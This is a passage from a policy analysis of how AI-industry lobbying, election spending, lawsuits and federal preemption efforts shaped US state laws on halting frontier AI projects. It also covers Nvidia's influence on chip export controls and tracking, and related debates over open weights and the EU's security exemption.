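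According to another analysis for the California Legislature, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and developers no longer had to publish their assessments of the risks of using models internally, though they must still send confidential summaries to the state's emergency office. The loss of the audits matters more for any future attempt to halt a project, because officials must now rely largely on what a developer or a whistleblower tells them.

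New York, by contrast, dropped a power to halt AI releases from a bill that its legislature had already passed. Fisher Phillips' *New York Poised to Enact First of Its Kind AI Safety Law* explains that the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as it stood in June 2025, banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Willkie (2025). The state could therefore have asked a court to stop a release, though not a training run.

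Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban and relies on published safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency reports. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers use the transparency reports to summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

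Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* puts the new maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million and reports that the attorney general can still seek an injunction to prevent continued violations. But an injunction can only enforce duties in the law. A judge could order a developer to publish its safety framework, but without the ban on releasing dangerous models, the judge would have no obvious ground for keeping one off the market.

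The evidence that companies caused this change is strong but circumstantial. The amendments resembled a law that the industry had come to tolerate. Leading the Future, a political spending network whose backers include OpenAI's president, named the act's co-author, Alex Bores, as its first target in November, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign. CSIS reports that the audits in the original bill were also dropped after "fierce opposition".

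Hochul may also have wanted the country's two main technology states to have the same rules, and some critics objected to the ban on principle. The libertarian Reason Foundation complained in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. This is a serious objection to any power to halt AI projects, because the official using it has to act on a prediction. It could have justified a clearer definition of unreasonable risk or a stricter role for the courts, but the amendments removed the ban altogether.

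SB 813, another California bill from 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that lost its certificate would have lost this defence but could have continued to train and sell the model. The bill would therefore have changed developers' liability for taking risks without changing the state's capacity to halt their projects.

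CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. So far, this pattern holds for powers to halt AI projects. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York required a kill switch (a way to shut down a model completely).

But the finding overstates legislatures' reluctance. Both houses in California passed SB 1047, and both houses in New York passed the RAISE Act with its ban. In each state the governor was the obstacle, so a different governor might have changed the result. Illinois doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because its SB 315 requires the outside audits that California and New York dropped from their laws, although it contains no kill switch.

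These laws' resemblance to companies' existing practices is also weak evidence of lobbying. Companies may have shaped the laws, but companies and legislators also drew on many of the same experts. CSIS points out that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, and that one of the code's vice-chairs co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto.

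CSIS's analysis ends in June 2026, and its claim that the kill switch had lost support already looks dated. In September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that raised the idea of emergency shutdown procedures and independent safety monitors inside AI companies, even though a kill switch provision had helped to sink a bill in 2024.

### Money and lawsuits

Lobbying disclosures show that AI companies are spending more to influence the US federal government. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Companies must disclose the subjects they lobbied on and the total they spent, but not which side they took on a bill or which clauses they wanted removed. The disclosures therefore cannot link spending to the loss of a particular power to stop AI projects.

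Election spending is far larger. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 and raised over $140 million from donors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It favors light federal regulation over separate state laws. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

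NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the November 2026 elections, while Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and had little record on AI, so its higher win rate does not show that its money was more effective.

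The networks' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in which Bores ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of election records, puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June even though more was spent for him than against him, so money alone cannot explain his defeat. The primary came six months after New York dropped the release ban, so its result cannot have caused that change.

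A campaign like this could still affect other legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten them away from regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, the main effect would be bills that legislators never introduce, which are hard to count. To detect it, researchers would need drafts, emails or interviews showing that a legislator dropped a power to halt AI projects for fear of the network. Some of the money is also hard to trace because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

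At least some legislators were not deterred. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes a Democratic victory in which candidates used voters' dislike of data centres and the AI industry against their opponents. Bores said the spending against him had drawn attention to the issue.

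Companies can also go to court. In April 2026, Musk's company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing a law that required developers of "high-risk" AI to disclose information and reduce risks. The law covers systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing, education, health care and financial services. According to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*, xAI argued that the requirements violated its right to free speech, partly because they would force it to change its model Grok to reflect the state's views on diversity. The Justice Department also sued.

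Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, about five weeks after xAI sued and before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC said it removed many safety and testing requirements. The timing suggests that the lawsuits added pressure, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The rules Colorado lost concerned discrimination and disclosure, not the power to stop a frontier project.

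If xAI's free-speech argument succeeded in another case, however, a developer could argue that an order not to release a model restricts its speech. A judge might then require stronger evidence of danger before allowing the order. An order to stop training would be harder to challenge this way because training communicates nothing.

Lobbying also fails fairly often. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, in a hearing and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it. Anyone who looked only at California's veto and New York's amendments would overestimate what companies can achieve.

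### The campaign for preemption

Preemption could remove the powers of all 50 states at once. In May 2025, a House committee added to a budget bill a 10-year ban on enforcing state laws on AI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Congress* describes it as covering "any state law or regulation" on AI and automated decisions. State courts therefore could not have used a state AI law to stop a dangerous model until 2035, and Congress was not offering a federal power as a replacement. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

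Supporters tried again in November, proposing to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general objected (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up for States’*), and Congress left it out. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considers "onerous".

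An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one works through lawsuits and money. The administration followed it in March 2026 with a plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these steps was a statute. EPIC argues that the president and the commission have no authority to preempt state laws on their own.

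Congress does have the authority to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a plan to do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would stop states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on telling the public about risks, outside audits and incident reports.

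This is much narrower than the 2025 ban, and a power to halt is not among the three areas. A state could argue that it may still let a court block a dangerous model. But the attorney general would need evidence to bring such a case, and the bill would limit new state rules on the audits and reports that could supply it, so the state might lose much of the information it needs to use its power to order a halt.

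On 19 November, after Democrats had won majorities in both houses, Trahan released an outline that would turn this limit into "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. As of early December, no federal statute had preempted the state AI laws, and the leading House bill was moving away from what the industry had asked for.

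The industry has a reasonable case against a patchwork of state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that federal preemption of state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

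CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example at a debate on 1 December. Some state laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed for those checks. He warned that the costs could make some services, particularly those run by smaller businesses, withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a mild exit threat on behalf of a whole industry. Because he named no company, legislators cannot check the threat against anyone's finances.

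The argument is weaker against laws on frontier models. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which can afford lawyers in two states. CSIS finds that state bills differ, for example in how soon a developer must report an incident, but have broadly similar requirements for safety frameworks, risk assessments and publication. A company can follow the strictest version of each rule without much trouble.

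The best argument for federal control over halts is that a dangerous model threatens people in every state. Even some defenders of state power accept this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, said at the same debate that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and the National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. But if Congress preempted state laws before creating a federal power to halt projects, neither level of government could stop a dangerous project under an AI law.

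### Companies that ask for binding rules

Some industry lobbying has supported powers to halt AI projects. In May 2023, the same month as his threat to leave the EU, Altman told a US Senate committee that he favoured creating an agency that would license powerful AI projects and could revoke the licences, which could have allowed it to stop development. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

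OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, but such rules would not necessarily include a power to halt AI projects. In a letter to Governor Newsom on 20 October, it supported shutdown controls and auditors inside AI companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* that OpenAI did not support letting courts block risky models.

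In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic supported letting courts suspend AI models. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to suspend a model if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió a California que los tribunales puedan suspender modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the order could cover customers' use of the model, the company's internal use and further development. That is broader than anything the RAISE Act ever allowed, and it would include automated AI research, which a ban on sales cannot stop.

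Reports differ on what Anthropic thinks of kill switches. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reports that the company opposes laws requiring them and prefers to disable a single AI agent or cut off one customer. Infobae and Stanciuc report that Anthropic wants every leading company to be able to stop its models quickly, but thinks a law covering only shutdowns would give false reassurance. Either way, a court order to suspend a model would be of little use if the company could not carry it out quickly.

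Anthropic has its own reasons to prefer courts. In June, the US government restricted two of the company's models by an order that took effect immediately. Under Anthropic's proposal, officials would first have to convince a judge. A developer can sincerely support a power to halt AI projects and also want it to be hard to use. Other developers also disliked the government's improvised methods. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives who spoke to Politico considered these methods more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed.

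Critics suspect that large companies instead ask for rules because smaller competitors cannot afford to follow them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" after it supported SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

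The suspicion is strongest for a licensing system like the one Altman described, because a newcomer would need permission before it could compete. It is much weaker for SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. It is weaker still for court orders against dangerous models, because they cost a company nothing until an attorney general goes to court, and the most likely targets are the leading developers. However, paying for permanent evaluators could become a burden for a start-up that grows past the revenue threshold.

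Another objection is that companies support weak rules to prevent stronger ones. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety evaluations, even useful ones, can steer governments towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. It quotes Amodei's response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". His point may be fair scientifically and still serve Anthropic's interests. Anthropic's letter partly answers this objection, because developers would pay into a state-run fund instead of hiring their own evaluators, and officials would grade the evaluators' work.

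A draft bill that Anthropic gave to federal legislators would let a court block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Existing state laws use similar figures, but mostly to decide what developers must assess and report. Under the draft bill, the government would have to show a judge that a disaster on this scale was a real possibility before one happened, using evidence held mostly in the developer's own systems.

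## Industry influence on national security restrictions

A law that lets officials stop a dangerous AI project is of little use if the project runs on chips in a country where they have no authority. US export controls, which are meant to protect national security and aimed mostly at China, partly determine where AI chips are. Companies lobby on these controls, and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has billions of dollars in sales at stake.

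US officials can order an American company to switch off its chips in Malaysia. But if a Chinese company has bought chips and installed them in China, only the Chinese government can reliably stop their use. The US could refuse to sell that company more chips, but the ones it has would keep working. Much the same is true of model weights once a copy is in China.

Supporters of wider sales argue that these sales give the US more power over foreign projects, because companies that build on American chips and software will need more of them and the US can threaten to cut off supply. Whether they are right depends on what the buyer would have used otherwise. If a Chinese developer could get equally good chips from Huawei, the US loses little by selling to it. If it could not, the sale lets it do work that the US can no longer stop.

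### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Most other countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, plus any that went to data centres meeting strict security conditions.

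The rule also introduced a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The limits on chips mattered at least as much for a future halt. American cloud companies that wanted a general permit had to keep half their AI compute in the US and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside the group of allies.

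Officials had reason to worry about where data centres were being built. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of Malaysia's new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American leadership. Oracle, which rents out chips around the world, warned that the rule would give much of the market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but asked the new administration to drop the limits on friendly countries such as Poland and India. OpenAI suggested keeping the rule's three groups of countries but moving more countries into the first. Anthropic supported the rule and wanted it to be stricter about small orders that needed no licence.

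In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. BIS kept its existing restrictions on China and, according to Mondaq, warned cloud companies about training models for Chinese customers. But it did not replace the limits on other countries until the remote-access rule of November 2026.

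Nvidia got what it wanted, but this is weak evidence that its lobbying caused the decision. The governments of several restricted countries had also complained, and the new administration was revoking many of Biden's policies anyway.

### Chip sales to China

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring an export licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion loss. A month later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said they had driven Chinese companies to domestic suppliers and prompted Beijing to invest aggressively in its own chips, according to Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*.

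The administration changed its mind that summer, after Huang met Trump. In August, it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. Members of Congress from both parties objected that the government was selling exceptions to a security rule. The deal did Nvidia little good because Beijing discouraged companies from buying its chips. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero*.

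Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese ones could. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Amazon and Microsoft, which would have had priority in buying the chips, reportedly supported it, as did Anthropic. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with the White House's backing, and Congress left it out of the final bill that December, according to Eastland. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

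In the same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule carried this out by having BIS review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers, and each chip had to pass through the US for testing and a 25% tariff. Newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, remained off limits. Democrats said the sales would help the Chinese military, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

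Nvidia also tried to shape the conditions. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor, describes a January call in which the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told officials that Trump wanted them to move quickly. The draft conditions required sellers to know who a buyer's cloud customers were, which Teter called a deal-killer. They also required sellers to vet anyone buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

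Nvidia also showed the draft to some of its Chinese customers. According to a congressional summary of Teter's testimony, Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, asked Teter to explain the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the edits. BIS says that agencies routinely discuss licence conditions with companies.

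Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military received 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The department replied that its rule had added significant security requirements.

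Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

The policy began to change in November 2026, when Nvidia said on the 17th that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. It did not explain why.

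By early December, the three chip bills attached to the defence package looked likely to become law. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more control over licences. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by allied countries. Equipment makers won one concession on the Match Act, which would now require US permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of banning them from doing so.

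### How large a training run the H200 licences allow

The licence records can be used to estimate how much computing power the H200 decision could have put outside US reach. The limit in the November remote-access rule, 12 million units of processing performance, equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 units per chip, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H200 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16 bits.

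Chips rarely reach their top speed in training. At 40% of it, the size of a run is

training compute = number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> × seconds

and a 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds.

| Chips | Compute in a 90-day run | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 289 days |
| 75,000 (approved for Alibaba) | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 39 days |
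| 150,000 (approved for Tencent) | 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 19 days |
| 879,000 (all approvals) | 2.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 3.3 days |

The figures for Alibaba and Tencent come from The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). With its full allocation, Tencent could have passed the Diffusion Rule's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in under three weeks. All the approved chips together have about half as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But no single company would have had them all, and each would have needed some of its chips to serve customers. The calculation also treats every chip as an H200, though some were AMD's similar MI325X.

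Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that Nvidia had delivered none, because buyers pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

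By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Financial Express also cites a Reuters report that 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the quarter ending in October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have received at most $4,000 for each, far below the normal price. The 600,000 figure may be wrong, or many of the chips may have come from other sellers or been sold in other quarters.

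Even 10,000 chips can reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, in 29 days. A Chinese developer could have done the same training run on chips rented in Malaysia. But the US could have pressured the Malaysian data centre to end the rental, whereas it has little control over chips that the developer owns in China.

### The dispute over tracking chips

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require companies to show where exported chips are. Probably the most reliable method it allows is a "ping", in which a server sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away.

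Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that chip tracking would need entirely new technology and would be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a bill to mandate chip tracking and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

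Foster's account is not proof, since nobody wrote the remark down and he wants the bill to pass. A company can also think tracking is possible without being confident it would work on millions of chips. Nvidia's later actions are stronger evidence for his account. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can show which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced questions in the House, it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use the software for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use.

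Nvidia also argued that "kill switches" in chips would help hackers. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown, but the Chip Security Act does not require remote shutdown. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the bill would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. During a halt, the bill would therefore help officials locate chips without giving them the means to stop the work. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

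The bill also gives the Commerce Department a lot of discretion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department a year to introduce the requirement and lets it accept "periodic" audits instead of pings. A smuggler who knows when an audit is coming could move chips beforehand. Rehman blames lobbying for deadlines longer than those in the first draft, but calls this an assumption and offers no direct evidence.

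### How much lobbying explains

Each major decision that went Nvidia's way also has a plausible explanation other than lobbying.

| Decision | What Nvidia got | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Everything it asked for | New administration; complaints from friendly governments |
| H20 licences, summer 2025 | Renewed sales, after a loss in April | Trade talks with China; 15% of the revenue |
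| Removal of the GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Everything it asked for | The White House wanted to keep control over exports |
| H200 licences, from December 2025 | Sales under conditions | An agreement with Xi Jinping; a 25% payment |

Nvidia had access to the people making the decisions, though access only gives a company the chance to persuade officials. Huang travelled with Trump to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that after Huang resigned, Trump called him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

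The timing also suggests industry influence. The GAIN AI Act disappeared after Huang met Trump, and the H200 decision followed soon after. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed out that Nvidia reportedly gave $25 million towards a White House ballroom months before that decision, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. However, the government was also loosening controls as part of its trade talks with China. In November 2025, it suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The trade talks could also explain the H200 decision, especially since Trump presented it as an agreement with Xi.

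Spending mostly shows how much a company cares about a rule. Banks's figure of $5 million is much smaller than the $7.9 billion Nvidia received from customers headquartered in China in one quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). A change in a rule's text that matched a company's request would be better evidence of influence, as it was when California amended SB 1047. For the H200, investigators know some of what Nvidia and its Chinese customers requested, but they would need to compare successive drafts with the final licence conditions to see what officials accepted.

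The main rival explanation is that officials sincerely believed wider sales would keep other countries dependent on American technology. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." This belief fits the decisions to drop limits on friendly countries and to let China buy older chips but not the newest. It does less to explain why BIS would approve sales over other agencies' security objections, if the reports are right.

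But officials may hold this belief because Huang spent years telling them that the world's AI should run on American technology. That would be influence by Nvidia, but it would be regulatory capture only if the policy also harmed the public interest, which depends on whether his argument is correct.

China's behaviour gives limited support to the argument that chip sales would keep it dependent on American suppliers. Beijing told companies to hold back from buying Nvidia's H20 and H200, so it was clearly trying to avoid that dependence. Huang can reply that Beijing had already learned from US restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market. That may be true in the long run, but Huawei's output is far too small to replace Nvidia's, so for now chip sales let Chinese buyers train more than they otherwise could.

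The events of November 2026 are also inconclusive. Congress moved towards stricter controls just as Nvidia's best lobbyist lost his standing, which suggests that he had been holding Congress back. But Democrats also won both houses that month, and new reports of smuggling gave legislators a reason to act whatever Nvidia wanted. BIS described the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed. Lobbying that works on one agency can therefore fail if another takes over the decision.

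The case that industry influence was decisive is strongest for the GAIN AI Act, because Nvidia campaigned against a specific bill that the Senate had already passed. But Nvidia could not prevent the H20 restrictions in April 2025, and it has not won permission to sell Blackwell chips to China.

### The argument that safety rules help China

AI companies and their allies also use competition with China to oppose safety rules at home. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws said that the US would lose the race without it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three premises:

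1. A country that develops AI faster gains a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. The lead protects the country more than the rules would.

Abiri rejects the first premise because AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that gives up its safety rules to move faster may keep the advantage for only a few months. But a small lead can also be used to argue against a halt. If China is three months behind, a six-month halt in the US could put China ahead. Those months would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the first country to automate AI research will pull away from the rest. Test scores also understate the American advantage, since the US has about seven times as much AI compute as China and can run many more copies of a model.

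On the second premise, Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the evidence comes from environmental regulation, where a review of the research found generally small effects on competitiveness. This argument works well against companies' complaints about publishing a safety framework or reporting incidents, but poorly against complaints about a long halt, which would slow a developer by definition.

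The third premise is the most important. Abiri argues that racing without rules makes a country less safe, first by making cyberattacks and misinformation easier, then by helping more people build biological weapons, and eventually by leading to AI that nobody can control. Each country drops its rules because it expects its rivals to do so, and all end up in more danger without any lasting advantage.

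The best reply is that a country can regulate only the projects within its reach. If the US halts a dangerous project and a Chinese company completes a similar one six months later, Americans face nearly the same risk, and their own developers may be less able to help defend against it. Abiri could answer that six months might be enough to develop a defence or negotiate with China. A halt also removes the danger of the American model being stolen or its developer losing control of it. On balance, the reply is a strong argument against a long unilateral halt, but it does not justify giving up the power to halt projects, which a government would need to carry out any agreement with China.

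Chip exports also affect how convincing the China argument is. The US would lose less from a unilateral halt if Chinese developers were far behind and short of chips, and selling them advanced chips helps them catch up. Nvidia's success in selling chips to China would therefore make it harder for the US to halt its own developers.

### Open weights

US export law generally does not cover published technology, so publishing a model's weights generally takes them outside US export controls. The Diffusion Rule followed this principle by exempting open-weight models. A government that wants to prevent dangerous weights from spreading would have to act before the developer releases them.

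The US considered restricting AI models with open weights. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to study their risks, and Meta, which had published its Llama models, argued against restrictions. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal them anyway, and that it would mainly hurt American start-ups and universities. That month, the department recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet, because it did not have enough evidence that they were more dangerous than closed ones.

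The recommendation matched Meta's position, but many academics and small companies had asked for the same thing, and there was little evidence of harm at the time. In May 2024, a House committee had approved a bill that would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI models more directly, but it did not become law. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the recommendation and encouraged open models, partly so that other countries would build on American models rather than Chinese ones.

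Nvidia makes the same argument for selling chips, but open weights give the US less leverage. A country that depends on American chips needs new ones every few years, so the US can cut off its supply. Once a foreign company has downloaded a model's weights, it can keep using them whatever the US does.

### Military and national security uses in the EU

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company builds or runs them. If the company also sells such a system for civilian use, the Act covers that use.

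The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act exempted only military systems. National governments added an exemption for national security in December 2022, and it stayed in the final law although the European Parliament's version had left it out. The journalism group Investigate Europe reported in January 2025 that France had led the push for broad security exemptions. The governments also had a legal argument, since the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to member states. The evidence therefore suggests that the exemption came more from governments protecting their own freedom to use AI than from companies seeking lighter rules, though companies that sell to those governments benefit.

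Because of the exclusion, the Commission could not use the Act to withdraw a dangerous system built only for a country's armed forces or intelligence services. Only the national government could stop it, and that government would often be the customer that ordered it.

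## Legal powers to halt an AI project

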